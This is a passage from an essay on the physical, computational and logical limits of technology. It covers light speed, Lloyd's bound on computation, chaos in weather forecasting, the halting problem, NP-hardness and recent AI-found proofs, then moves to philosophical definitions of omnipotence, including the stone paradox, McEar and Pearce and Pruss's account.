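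| III | Breaks known laws | Only if physics changes fundamentally | Perpetual motion, seeing the future |

Class II mostly reflects our ignorance, although the table looks like a scale of difficulty. Some solutions of Einstein's equations contain shortcuts through space or paths into the past, and physicists do not know whether anything could create them. If something could, time machines are physically possible but very difficult to build; otherwise they are impossible, like perpetual motion machines. On Deutsch's view, Class II is therefore empty, because everything listed there belongs in one of the other two classes, though we do not know which.

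"In modified form" is also vague. Kaku's force field is a layered screen of hot plasma, laser beams and carbon nanotubes, and it is debatable whether that is the force field of science fiction or a substitute for it. The dates are guesses about how fast research will go, which is a separate question from what physics allows. The classes apply to kinds of technology, so they can't be used to judge the case of the person in the fire, where the obstacle is the loss of one particular record.

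### Lem on competing with nature

In *Summa Technologiae* (1964), the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem asked how far technology could imitate and then surpass nature. The title plays on Thomas Aquinas's *Summa Theologiae*, and one chapter is called "Prolegomena to Omnipotence".

Lem treats nature as a designer with whom engineers can compete. They first learn to copy its products so well that nobody can tell the artificial from the natural. Then they use nature to do what it cannot do by itself. He calls the final stage "pantocreatics", the ability to achieve every possible goal, including those that nature never realises.

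The word "possible" matters because Lem accepts that nature forbids some things, such as getting energy from nothing or travelling faster than light. In his example, engineers might one day make a copy of Napoleon, but they could not make a faithful copy that flew by flapping its arms. For that they would have to build a separate world in which wishing to fly was enough. The more completely they isolated that world from ours, the more its laws could differ.

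Lem expects the objection that this is cheating, since the builders have arranged for the wish to come true. He answers that nature likewise arranged for the objector to have a heart and a spine, so if a built-in arrangement is a fraud, every living body is one too.

This answers the charge of cheating, but the builders remain subject to the laws of their own world. Lem describes a world whose inhabitants would find that our laws of thermodynamics did not apply. Energy would seem to them to come from nothing, but the builders would be secretly supplying all of it from outside.

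Lem is more cautious elsewhere in the book. In a passage reprinted on the *chaos and order* page of his official website, he writes that people may pick their own goals, but "our way of getting there is chosen by Nature". For example, people can fly in aircraft, but not by flapping their arms. We may achieve something close to immortality, but only by giving up our present bodies. Travellers who hibernate for millions of years will wake to find their culture gone. Lem thinks people could eventually reach any goal they liked, but would sometimes see in advance that what they had to give up made the goal absurd.

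He took this further in *The Cyberiad*, a collection of comic stories about two robot inventors, Trurl and Klapaucius. According to the All The Tropes page on *The Cyberiad*, Klapaucius discovers a race at the Highest Possible Level of Development. They are nearly omnipotent but do nothing all day, because they have concluded that there is no point in trying. They also maintain that nobody can force happiness on another civilisation, which must struggle to build its own society. They are proved right when a drug that makes everyone share one another's feelings causes widespread misery.

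Lem's idlers are an extreme case of something that Bostrom also points out, that obtaining a capability does not mean using it.

### A plastic world and its limits

Bostrom's 2024 book *Deep Utopia* is about what people would do with their time if technology had solved every practical problem. He calls a world "plastic" when its inhabitants can easily arrange their surroundings however they like. He illustrates this with a room full of assorted atoms and a source of energy. You ask aloud for a desk, a fireplace and a puppy, and a little later you open the door and find them there. The process gives off some waste heat.

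People in such a world could also change themselves. Bostrom calls this autopotency, complete power over oneself, including one's own mind. An autopotent person could choose to feel constant joy, find stamp collecting fascinating or take the shape of a lion. In one sense this removes the idlers' problem, since anyone who found life pointless could choose to stop feeling that way. It also raises the question of whether they would have any reason to do so, which much of the book discusses.

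Even in a plastic world, some wishes would fail because of other people. Two people who both want to be the tallest person alive cannot both succeed, however easily they can change their height. Nobody can have complete power over another person's mind if everyone has complete power over their own. You could ask the room for someone who looked and talked exactly like the woman you loved and who adored you, but whether the woman herself loved you would still be up to her.

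Other wishes depend on the past. A mature civilisation could make an atom-for-atom copy of the *Mona Lisa*, but Leonardo would not have painted it. You could give yourself a vivid memory of being the first person to climb Everest, but the memory would be false. Some of the purposes that Bostrom thinks might survive in a plastic world also depend on the past. Honouring the dead, for example, only makes sense if particular people once lived.

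Constructor theory helps explain why technology cannot supply these things. Deutsch allows a task to specify only an object's intrinsic features, such as its shape and composition, not its name or location. Turning the Eiffel Tower into a billion toy models of itself is therefore not a task, but it is a task to turn a structure built to the same specification into toy models. Who painted a picture is not an intrinsic feature either. No process that starts from a blank panel today could give the panel that history, even if it reproduced the picture atom for atom.

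## Limits that better technology cannot remove

A civilisation at technological maturity would still face limits, some more certain than others. It could not outrun light unless relativity is wrong, and experimenters have tested relativity for over a century. It could not write a program that determines whether any given program halts, because the existence of such a program would imply a contradiction. Many computer scientists also believe that certain problems will always take enormous amounts of computing, but nobody has proved it, and a well-known version of that belief turned out to be false in October 2026. It therefore helps to ask, for each limit, what would have to be false for it to fail.

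### Light speed and horizons

In relativity, a mass m moving at speed v has kinetic energy (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²) and c is the speed of light. Accelerating one kilogram to 99% of light speed takes 5.5 × 10¹⁷ joules, about as much energy as humanity uses in eight hours. Accelerating it to 99.99% takes as much as humanity uses in nearly four days. The energy grows without limit as v approaches c, so no engine, however good, can accelerate a mass to light speed.

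This argument covers only pushing, not the shortcuts through space that Kaku put in his Class II. Those shortcuts face a more general difficulty. Observers moving relative to one another disagree about the order of events too far apart for light to connect. For some of them, a signal that outran light would arrive before it was sent, and two such signals could be combined so that a reply arrived before the question. Faster-than-light signalling therefore requires either that relativity is wrong about this or that effects can come before their causes.

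Light speed also puts most of the universe out of reach. The space between distant galaxies is expanding, and the expansion is accelerating. A ship that left today at almost the speed of light could never reach a galaxy now more than about 17 billion light years away. Astronomers can see light emitted long ago by matter that is now up to 46 billion light years away. Since (17/46)³ is about 0.05, some 95% of the galaxies in the observable universe are already unreachable.

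This limit depends on the universe's expansion continuing to accelerate. Results from the DESI galaxy survey in 2024 and 2025 hinted that dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, may be weakening. If it faded away, the horizon would disappear too, although the speed of light would still limit every journey.

### How fast matter can compute

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Lloyd puts a limit on computers that nobody has designed yet by asking how fast any physical thing can change, whatever its design.

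A computer takes a step when some part of it goes from one state to another that can be reliably told apart from the first, as 0 can from 1. In quantum mechanics, a system with one exact energy never changes in any way that can be observed. To change, it has to be in a combination of states with different energies. The simplest case is an equal mixture of two states with energies 0 and 2E, so that the average energy is E. The two parts drift out of step at a rate of 2E/ħ radians per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule seconds. When they are half a cycle apart, which is π radians, the system has reached a fully distinguishable state. The time this takes is

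t = πħ / 2E.

Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with average energy E, measured from its lowest possible energy, needs at least πħ/2E seconds to change from one state to another that is fully distinguishable from it, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. A computer can therefore take at most 2E/πħ steps per second. One kilogram of matter contains mc² = 9.0 × 10¹⁶ joules, which would allow at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ steps per second. By comparison, Gurses gives the speed of El Capitan, the leading supercomputer of 2025, as 1.8 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations per second.

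Running many processors in parallel does not increase the total number of operations per second. If a designer divides the energy equally among a thousand logic gates, each gate works at a thousandth of the speed, so the total stays the same. Lloyd's limit is also separate from Landauer's bound, which concerns the heat from erasing bits, whereas Lloyd's limit covers reversible steps too. It depends on the computer's mass, while Gurses's count depends on its power draw.

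The figure is an upper limit, and probably a very generous one. It assumes that all the energy in the computer's mass goes into computing, and Lloyd says there is no guarantee that anyone will ever reach it. Small quantum computers already flip single bits as fast as the formula allows for the energy involved in the flip, but that energy is a tiny fraction of the energy in the machine. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity imposes a tighter limit of 10⁴² steps per second on a one-kilogram quantum computer that takes one step at a time.

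The ceiling itself is also disputed. Margolus and Levitin's theorem follows from quantum mechanics, but it limits changes between fully distinguishable states. The physicist Stephen Jordan has described computers whose successive states overlap, which lets them run faster than the formula allows for their energy. On this view, energy alone does not limit speed, and deriving a limit takes further premises, for example about how densely information can be packed. I trust the theorem completely as long as quantum mechanics holds, but I trust the figure of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ somewhat less.

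### Errors that grow

Knowing the future is hard for a different reason. Chaotic systems amplify small errors exponentially. If a forecaster starts with an error δ and errors grow at a rate λ, the error after time t is δe^(λt). The forecast is ruined when the error reaches some size Δ, which happens at

t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

Because of the logarithm, better measurement extends a forecast very little. A measurement a thousand times better adds ln(1000)/λ, or 6.9/λ, and one a million times better adds only twice that. Errors in large weather systems double about every three days (Palmer, 2024, *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*), so λ is about 0.23 per day and a thousandfold improvement adds 30 days. Forecasting one town's weather a year ahead would require an initial error about 4 × 10³⁶ times smaller than the error that ruins the forecast. Even if a forecast counted as ruined only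 when it misplaced a storm by 1,000 kilometres, the forecaster would have to start by locating the storm to within about 2 × 10⁻³¹ metres, far less than the width of a proton, which is roughly 10⁻¹⁵ metres.

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) use chaos to argue that there are limits to what any intelligence can do. They assume a superintelligence with unlimited computing power and memory, bound only by the laws of physics. In 1814, Pierre-Simon Laplace described a mind that knows the position of everything and the forces on it, and so can foresee the whole future. Heninger and Johnson reply that such a mind would need perfect measurements, because approximate ones soon stop being useful in a chaotic system.

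*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) describes a ball bouncing without friction between three round discs, each with a radius R of 2 centimetres and at least L = 5 centimetres from the next. Two possible paths that start a tiny distance apart hit the curved disc at slightly different places, where its surface faces in slightly different directions, and the bounce doubles the difference in angle. By the next disc, the gap between the paths has grown by a factor of at least 2L/R, which is 5. An error the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces, which is too large to predict whether the ball will hit the next disc.

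Heninger treats the width of an atom as the best precision that quantum mechanics allows, which is too pessimistic. For a steel ball weighing 80 grams, the uncertainty principle would allow a precision of roughly 10⁻¹⁷ metres before the resulting uncertainty in its velocity mattered as much. The limit would then come at about 22 bounces. This barely weakens the argument, because ten million times more precision adds only ten bounces, and the jostling of atoms in the ball and the discs would probably spoil the forecast well before the 22nd.

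### The weather may be worse than chaotic

The formula implies that a forecaster can predict as far ahead as they like if the initial error is small enough. Palmer, following a 1969 proposal by the meteorologist Edward Lorenz, argues that this may not be true of the weather.

The best global weather models divide the air into boxes about 10 kilometres wide and treat everything inside a box as uniform. Suppose that such a model gives good forecasts for seven days. Halving the width of the boxes brings in smaller eddies, but errors in smaller eddies grow faster. If they grow twice as fast, the improvement adds only three and a half days. The next halving adds half of that, and so on:

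(1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) × 7 = 14 days.

No computer or set of instruments could forecast the weather more than two weeks ahead unless the initial measurements had exactly zero error. If this is right, nobody could forecast a town's weather a year ahead by observation alone, and doing so belongs in a category beyond what is physically possible.

Nobody has proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, behave like this. In 2024 Palmer linked the question to the then unsolved problem of whether the equations' solutions always stay smooth. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that in September 2026 mathematicians at OpenAI, using 10,000 AI agents, showed that the solutions can "blow up". That answers the question about smoothness, but it doesn't show that errors in ordinary weather spread as Lorenz proposed. The evidence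 for this comes mostly from simulations. Selz and Craig's *Can AI‐Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* describes how tiny disturbances grow quickly in areas of rising air and affect even the largest weather patterns after about two weeks.

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) seems to contradict this. It describes "hindcasts", forecasts of past weather, that stayed useful for at least 33 days. The researchers used an AI weather model, GraphCast, to adjust the starting conditions until the forecasts improved. This shows that good starting conditions exist, at least for the model, but a real forecaster would have to find them without knowing how the weather turned out. The same starting conditions also improved forecasts less in a second AI model, Pangu-Weather. According to Palmer, an earlier test by Selz and Craig found that Pangu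 did not reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors at all. This growth is the butterfly effect, and results from a model that leaves it out are weak evidence that forecasters can overcome it.

Some features of a chaotic system remain predictable. We can say that London will be warmer next July than next January without predicting individual storms. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence might find statistical patterns that people have missed. They add that in some chaotic systems the statistics themselves change unpredictably, so even statistical forecasts fail.

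### Steering what you cannot predict

You can plan a strategy that works consistently without being able to predict what will happen, though Heninger concludes otherwise. Several readers pointed this out in the comments under *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* on the forum LessWrong. One quotes the writer Gwern as saying that professional pinball players can keep a ball in play for days, and mainly stop because they get tired. Heninger had already conceded that good players catch the ball on the flippers and avoid the chaotic parts of the table, so the 12-bounce limit on prediction does not cap their scores.

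An agent that can keep correcting the ball does not need a long forecast. Suppose it can locate the ball to a tenth of a millimetre and nudge it before every bounce. The error grows to about half a millimetre by the next disc, where the agent measures again and corrects it. It can do this indefinitely, even though the same precision would let it predict only three bounces ahead if it could not intervene. Fast control systems hold the very hot gas in experimental fusion reactors in a similar way, though the gas is chaotic and would otherwise escape in milliseconds.

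*Chaos in Humans* (AI Impacts, 2023), part of the same investigation as the pinball article, gives two requirements for steering a chaotic system. The agent has to act faster than the errors grow, which means within a time of about 1/λ, and its actions have to reach whatever is causing the errors. The second requirement could be very hard to meet for a human brain. If the brain amplifies the random motion of single atoms into decisions, a controller would have to intervene at the scale of atoms inside the person's head. If the randomness averages out at the level of neurons, the important disturbances come from outside, and someone who controls a person's surroundings may be able to control much of what the person does. AI Impacts finds evidence of chaos at nearly every scale from neurons to traffic, but no evidence that settles which of these is true of the brain.

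The ceiling on prediction applies to an agent that can observe but not intervene, or that can intervene just once. If the imaginary visitor announced the weather in one town for every day of next year and was right every time, control of the weather would be a better explanation than foresight.

### Questions no program can answer

Some limits do not depend on physics. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually halt. Suppose someone had written such a program, H. We could then write another, D, which takes the text of any program P and uses H to find out whether P halts when given its own text as input. D runs for ever if the answer is yes and halts if the answer is no. When D is given its own text, it therefore runs for ever if H's answer is that D halts, and halts if H's answer is that D runs for ever. H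 is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

A correct H would be very useful. For example, a simple program can go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and halt if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Using H to determine whether this program halts would settle Goldbach's conjecture without checking infinitely many numbers.

The theorem shows only that no single method can determine, for every program, whether it halts. It does not show that there is any particular program for which we can never find out. It also applies only to computers with unlimited memory. A computer with a fixed memory has a finite number of states, so in principle one can run it until it either halts or repeats a state. This is of little practical use, because the number of states doubles with every extra bit of memory.

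To get round the theorem, a civilisation would need a device that does something no program can imitate, such as completing infinitely many steps in a finite time. Known physics gives no reason to expect one. Even then, the same proof would apply to such devices, so none could decide which devices of its own kind halt.

### Two machines that predict each other

In 2008 David Wolpert, a physicist and computer scientist, proved a related limit on knowledge. He defined an inference device as anything that can be set up to address different questions and then gives a yes-or-no answer, such as a computer, a telescope with an astronomer, or a memory. His theorem states that at most one of two independent devices can infer the other's answer.

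The proof assumes that two independent devices, A and B, can each infer the other's answer. A can then be set up so that its answer always matches B's, and B can be set up to answer the question "Is A's answer no?", so that its answer is always the opposite of A's. Independence means that any set-up of A can occur together with any set-up of B, so these two can occur at once. A's answer would then have to be both the same as B's and the opposite of it, which is impossible.

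The theorem holds however fast the devices are and whatever they are made of, and it would hold even in a universe without chaos or quantum uncertainty. It assumes that the devices are independent and that an inference must be correct in every possible world where the device has the set-up used to make it. It does not apply to devices that are only usually right, and it would not apply if something in the universe always prevented the two awkward set-ups from occurring together. It also allows A to predict B perfectly as long as B cannot do the same to A. Two equally advanced civilisations could both have enormous knowledge, but they could not both count on perfect foresight about each other.

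### Problems that may only be expensive

"NP-hard" problems are a much weaker kind of limit than the halting theorem, though people sometimes cite both as proof that a superintelligence would have limits. A computer can solve all the usual examples of NP-hard problems if it has enough time, so the difficulty is how long they take.

On 18 March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden that was 855,597 units long. Anyone could check the length. Proving that no shorter trip existed took another fourteen months and the equivalent of about 85 years on a single computer, according to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026). P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where a yes answer comes with evidence that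 a computer can check that quickly, such as a trip within a given length. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP. Most experts think that P and NP differ, which would mean that no NP-hard problem has a fast method, but the question was still open in December 2026.

We would learn little about what an advanced civilisation could do even from a proof that P and NP differ. Every method for solving an NP-hard problem would then be slow on some inputs as the problems get larger, but those might not be the inputs that matter. The trip through Sweden belongs to an NP-hard class of problems, and people solved it exactly. A delivery company or a superintelligence can also often make do with a trip that is one per cent longer than the shortest.

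A stronger conjecture has already been disproved. The 3-SAT problem asks whether n true-or-false variables can be set to meet every condition on a list, where each condition involves three variables. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, is that every method needs exponentially many steps as n grows. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) gives the exact form, which is that for some constant c > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(cn) steps, even allowing an extra factor that grows like a power of the length of the list.

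In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an AI-found algorithm that disproved the hypothesis, which hundreds of studies had relied on. In an interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Paturi says he was surprised. Ryan Williams of MIT, who had publicly doubted the hypothesis for years, felt vindicated.

This has had no practical effect so far. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) calculates that algorithms of this type gain nothing on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, a number with more than 1,800 digits. No civilisation could store anywhere near that many bits, so nobody could write down a problem large enough to benefit. A mathematical limit of this kind can turn out to be entirely false without changing what anyone can do.

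A weaker conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, may replace it. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) show in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that this older hypothesis is equivalent to ruling out algorithms that take about 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε above zero. The new algorithms are slower than that, so they do not refute the hypothesis, and weaker forms of many of the old results can be derived from it.

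Other conjectured limits became theorems in the same few weeks. On 23 November OpenAI and Anthropic published separate proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic version of P ≠ NP conjectured in 1979. The determinant and the permanent are very similar ways of combining the numbers in a square grid. The determinant can be computed quickly, but the proofs imply that the permanent cannot be computed comparably fast by ordinary arithmetic. This does not settle P versus NP, but Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson as feeling for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far off.

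Earlier that month an AI system proved a conjecture by Aaronson and Andris Ambainis about quantum computers. Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* (2026) explains that, under this result, a quantum computer can be exponentially faster only on problems with a suitable structure, at least if we measure speed by how often the computer has to read its input. Quantum computers are therefore not a general way around hard problems.

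### Limits that have moved before

One objection is that scientists have announced limits before and been wrong, even when they reasoned well, as they did about the age of the Sun. If the Sun were a ball of burning coal, it would last about 5,000 years. The best energy source known in the nineteenth century was gravity, since a shrinking Sun heats up as its material falls inwards. Dividing the energy available, roughly GM²/R for a star of mass M and radius R, by the Sun's power output gives about 30 million years. Lord Kelvin wrote in 1862 that the Sun had probably not lit the Earth for as long as 100 million years, while Charles Darwin and many geologists thought the Earth's history required far more time.

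The Sun is about 4.6 billion years old and shines by fusing hydrogen. Kelvin correctly relied on the conservation of energy, but his list of energy sources was incomplete, and he had allowed that there might be unknown ones. He had run out of known sources, much as Rutherford later did with nuclear energy. Lloyd's argument and the one from relativity do not depend on such a list, so they fail only if the laws they rely on are wrong somewhere.

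Limits can also become tighter, as they did when the discovery that the universe's expansion is accelerating ended Dyson's hope of endless computation. In Dyson's scheme, living things would slow down as the universe cooled and hibernate for longer and longer, because a thought needs less energy at lower temperatures. But accelerating expansion creates a horizon that gives off very faint heat, which never fades. The temperature therefore stops falling, each irreversible step of computation still needs a fixed minimum amount of energy, and the store of energy runs out.

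*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* argues that a superintelligence might understand physics better than we do but very probably won't overturn the laws we already know, so it would still need an energy industry and its heat engines would still waste heat. That is a reasonable assumption about conservation of energy but a poor one about conjectures in computing, of which AI has just overturned one and proved two others.

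The limits can be sorted by how secure they are:

| Limit | Status | What would have to be false |
|---|---|---|
| No program decides halting for all programs | Theorem | Nothing, for programs; for other devices, that programs can imitate them |
| Two independent devices cannot each infer the other's answer | Theorem | That the devices are independent, or that they must always be right |
| Nothing outruns light | Well-tested law | Relativity, or the rule that causes come first |
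| At most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ steps per second for 1 kg | Theorem of a well-tested theory, with a disputed step | Quantum mechanics, or that each step must reach a fully distinguishable state |
| Better measurement adds little to forecasts of chaotic systems | Mathematics, given a measured rate of error growth | That errors keep growing at that rate |
| About 95% of visible galaxies are out of reach | Extrapolation from well-tested laws | That the expansion will keep accelerating |
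| No weather forecast beyond about two weeks | Conjecture, supported by simulations | That small errors spread upwards as Lorenz proposed |
| No fast general method for NP-hard problems | Conjecture | That P and NP differ |

The theorems at the top are certain, but they rule out little that anyone would want to do, since few plans depend on deciding whether every possible program halts. The light-speed limit is less certain than a theorem, but it constrains far more plans, including any that involve another star.

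## What omnipotence means

Many limits on technology would not apply to an omnipotent being, which could presumably outrun light by changing the laws of nature. It is less clear whether such a being could do something contradictory, such as write a program that determines whether any given program will halt, because the answer depends on what "omnipotence" means. Theologians and philosophers have defined it as power over everything, power over everything possible, and power that no being could exceed.

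### Three definitions

René Descartes held the strongest view. He wrote that God could have made it "not true that twice four make eight", so his God could presumably write the halting program too. Hardly anyone has followed him, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an argument that shows why. If God can make twice four equal nine, then it is possible that God does so. Necessarily, if God does so, twice four equals nine. It is therefore possible that twice four equals nine, which even Descartes did not accept. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Earl Conee rejects the first step and holds that a being can have a power it could not possibly use, though it is hard to see what having such a power would amount to.

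Thomas Aquinas limited omnipotence to what involves no contradiction. This excludes a program that solves the halting problem, but it allows faster-than-light signals. Many recent writers instead limit omnipotence to what is metaphysically possible, which also excludes gold with atomic number 78.

Even the power to bring about everything possible is too strong a definition of omnipotence. Rain could have fallen on a certain street yesterday, but if the street stayed dry, then on the usual view nobody can now bring it about that rain fell there. Similarly, neither an omnipotent being nor a mature civilisation could give a new copy of the *Mona Lisa* the history of having been painted by Leonardo. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a state of affairs in which a snowflake falls and no omnipotent being ever exists. That seems possible, and in a world without omnipotent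 beings you might bring it about by making a snowflake, but no omnipotent being could bring it about.

Partly because of such cases, the encyclopedia instead uses the comparative definition, on which a being is omnipotent if no being could exceed its overall power. Which beings count as omnipotent then depends on how widely we read "could". Gordon (2023), in *God, Über-God, and Unter-God*, imagines that ours is the only possible world and that humans are the most powerful beings in it. No possible being would then exceed our power, but we would obviously not be omnipotent. Gordon concludes that the comparison should include any being we can clearly imagine, whether or not it is possible. If that is right, a civilisation would not become omnipotent by reaching the physical limit on every scale of capability, because we can easily imagine a being that physics does not limit.

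### Why infinite energy is not enough

Another definition, that omnipotence is infinite power, leaves out control. A civilisation with infinite watts would have an infinite Kardashev index, but without control of that energy it could not do even a simple task such as threading a needle.

Anyone who defines omnipotence as infinite power would also have to specify which infinity they mean, because some infinities are larger than others. The mathematician Georg Cantor proved this in the nineteenth century. For example, there are more points on a line than there are counting numbers. Cantor also proved that there is no largest infinity.

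Counting the states of affairs that agents can bring about does not help to compare their power. An agent that can put a feather anywhere along a shelf but cannot move a boulder can bring about as many results as there are points on a line. A second agent can place both the feather and the boulder anywhere, so each of its results is a pair of positions. Cantor showed that there are no more pairs of points than single points. By this count the two agents are equally powerful, although the second can do everything the first can and also move the boulder.

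In *Omnipotence*, Oppy (2005) gives a general version of this objection to counting. He thinks a being would clearly be omnipotent if it could bring about whatever any other possible being could, even if some lesser being could bring about just as many things.

### The stone paradox

Could an omnipotent being make a stone too heavy for it to lift? If it could, there could be a stone it cannot lift. If it could not, there is a stone it cannot make. Either way, there seems to be something it cannot do, so nothing could be omnipotent.

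In 1963 George Mavrodes replied that the task is contradictory. An omnipotent being can lift any stone, so "a stone that an omnipotent being cannot lift" describes nothing, like "a round square". If omnipotence covers only what is possible, being unable to make such a stone is not a weakness.

Harry Frankfurt pointed out a year later that the paradox is not a problem for Descartes's view either. A being that can do the impossible can make a stone it cannot lift and then lift it, because the second feat is no more impossible than the first.

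In 1967 C. Wade Savage objected that Mavrodes assumes the being is omnipotent, which is exactly what the paradox disputes. Savage's own reply needs no such assumption. Write M(s) for "the being can make stone s" and L(s) for "the being can lift stone s". To say that it cannot make a stone it cannot lift is to say that there is no stone for which M(s) is true and L(s) is false. By ordinary logic,

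¬∃s (M(s) ∧ ¬L(s)) is equivalent to ∀s (M(s) → L(s)).

The right-hand side means that the being can lift every stone it can make, which is compatible with being able to make stones of any weight. A contributor to the website AskPhilosophers makes the same point by saying that, whatever weight you pick, God can make a stone that heavy and also lift it.

This shows that the being need not lack strength or stone. But a builder who pours a large enough block of concrete makes a stone that its maker cannot lift, which a being able to lift everything cannot do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two replies. First, a being that could give up its omnipotence could make the stone, become weak and then fail to lift it. The paradox is therefore a problem only for a being that could never lose its power, as many theologians believe of God. Second, omnipotence can be defined by the results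 a being can bring about instead of the actions it can perform. The being can then bring about the result that some stone is too heavy for its maker by getting a builder to pour the concrete.

### McEar

Omnipotence cannot be defined as a being's ability to do everything that is possible *for it*, although that would be a simpler way to excuse the being from making the stone. The definition would make McEar omnipotent, a character whom Alvin Plantinga introduced in 1967 and Richard La Croix later named. McEar can scratch his ear and by his nature can do nothing else, so he can do everything that is possible for him.

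Edward Wierenga replies that such a person could not exist. That seems likely, since anyone who scratches an ear also moves a finger and disturbs the air. But the example can succeed even if McEar is impossible. *The All Powerful, Perfectly Good, and Free God* suggests that defenders of the example could rely on the claim that *if* McEar existed, he would not be omnipotent. Morriston (2001), in *Omnipotence and necessary moral perfection*, adds that once we know McEar can only scratch his ear, we know he is not omnipotent, without first having to find out whether his nature prevents him from doing more.

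The McEar example shows why technological maturity is not a kind of omnipotence. A mature civilisation can do anything only in the sense that it can do nearly everything feasible for it, and in that sense McEar can do anything too. The civilisation is impressive because it can do vastly more than he can, not because it has come close to its own limit.

### Flint and Freddoso's repair

Flint and Freddoso (1983), in *Maximal Power*, get rid of McEar by asking what *anyone* could do. In outline, a being is omnipotent at a certain time if it can bring about every state of affairs that someone brings about at that time in any possible world that meets two conditions:

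- The world has the same history as the being's own world up to that time.
- The same facts hold there about what other agents would freely choose in any given situation.

McEar fails this test because in some of these worlds somebody lifts a stone. The condition about history means that an omnipotent being need not be able to change the past. The other condition concerns free choice. If Jones, left to himself this evening, would freely decide not to write to his wife, then nobody else can make him freely write in exactly that situation. They could force him to write, but then he would not be writing freely. This assumes that a choice is free only if nothing outside the agent causes it, which many philosophers deny.

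An omnipotent being could still influence free choices. A mother can get her child to choose Rice Krispies by offering only Rice Krispies and a cereal the child hates. Flint and Freddoso say that she "weakly" brings about the choice, whereas someone who lifts a box onto a shelf "strongly" brings about the result. Their definition of omnipotence accepts either way of bringing about any state of affairs.

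Oppy thinks this is too generous. If you can lift a heavy object onto a shelf and I can only ask somebody to do it for me, I am less powerful than you and so not omnipotent, even if my helper is always available. Morriston says much the same about a person who can get a cake only by asking someone else to bake it.

In *Giving Up Omnipotence*, Hill describes TIB, a being whose nature confines it to a box and who can only send telepathic orders to devoted minions. Between them the minions can do anything, so TIB can bring about any possible result. TIB cannot leave the box, but because leaving is impossible for it, this does not disqualify it under definitions of omnipotence that require only what is possible. Hill thinks TIB is obviously not omnipotent.

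Someone who cares only about results might disagree, since TIB always gets what it wants. Oppy's best answer is that such power is too fragile. It disappears when the helpers do, and a being should not stop being omnipotent because it has lost its helpers. A civilisation depends on its machines in much the same way, although it built them itself.

### A will that always succeeds

Pearce and Pruss (2012), in *Understanding omnipotence*, begin from two limits on human power. We are not completely free in what we will, and we often fail to carry out what we have willed. They define an omnipotent being as one with both perfect freedom of will and perfect efficacy of will. A being that succeeded in everything it tried would still not be omnipotent if some compulsion made it want only to scratch its ear.

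They define perfect efficacy with a formula:

x has perfect efficacy of will if and only if, for every p, □((x wills p) □→ (x intentionally brings about p)).

Here p is any proposition, such as "the mountain is in the next valley". The box □ means "necessarily", and the arrow □→ means "if the first statement were true, the second would be". Success has to follow necessarily from willing, so a perfect record of success is not enough for omnipotence.

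Hill's objection arises because the formula applies even when p is impossible. It implies that if God willed every necessary truth to be false, they would all be false. Philosophers usually test a claim of this form by looking at the situations most like the actual one in which the "if" part holds. Hill compares two impossible situations in which God wills this, one where God fails and one where God succeeds. Only a few necessary truths are false in the first, compared with infinitely many in the second, so the first is more like reality and the claim comes out false.

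Pearce (2017) answers in *Counterpossible Dependence and the Efficacy of the Divine Will* that we cannot reason about impossible situations in this way, because ordinary logic need not hold in them. In one of them, "every necessary truth is false" might be true while each necessary truth remained true. His own test is to make the change that the "if" part describes and see what follows from the natures of the things involved. If God willed something absurd, God's rationality would be different but the efficacy of God's will would not, so the absurd thing would happen. Pearce accepts that if God were irrational, there might therefore be true contradictions. He avoids Descartes's position because he thinks God's rationality makes it impossible for God to will anything absurd.

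Sarah Adams raises a problem that seems deeper. Whether a being's will always succeeds appears to depend partly on whether anything else is strong enough to resist it. Omnipotence would then be partly a fact about the being's surroundings, like being the tallest person in a room, but most theists take it to be a fact about God alone.

Pearce replies by distinguishing two kinds of will. A causing will brings about its result through a series of separate events. When a golfer tries to sink a putt, the decision causes the arms to swing, the club to hit the ball and the ball to roll. The golfer controls the ball only indirectly and does not control the wind at all, so the putt can miss. With a grounding will, the result is nothing over and above the act of willing, as a statue is nothing over and above the clay it consists of. Because the result is not a separate event, nothing can come between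 it and the willing, so no rival could interfere.

Human beings may have grounding wills in a few small matters. Pearce's example is forming a resolution, since being resolved may be nothing more than choosing to be resolved. It is much harder to imagine moving a mountain that way. Some philosophers doubt that grounding makes sense at all, but the idea at least shows what sort of will could never fail.

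### Gordon's Über-God

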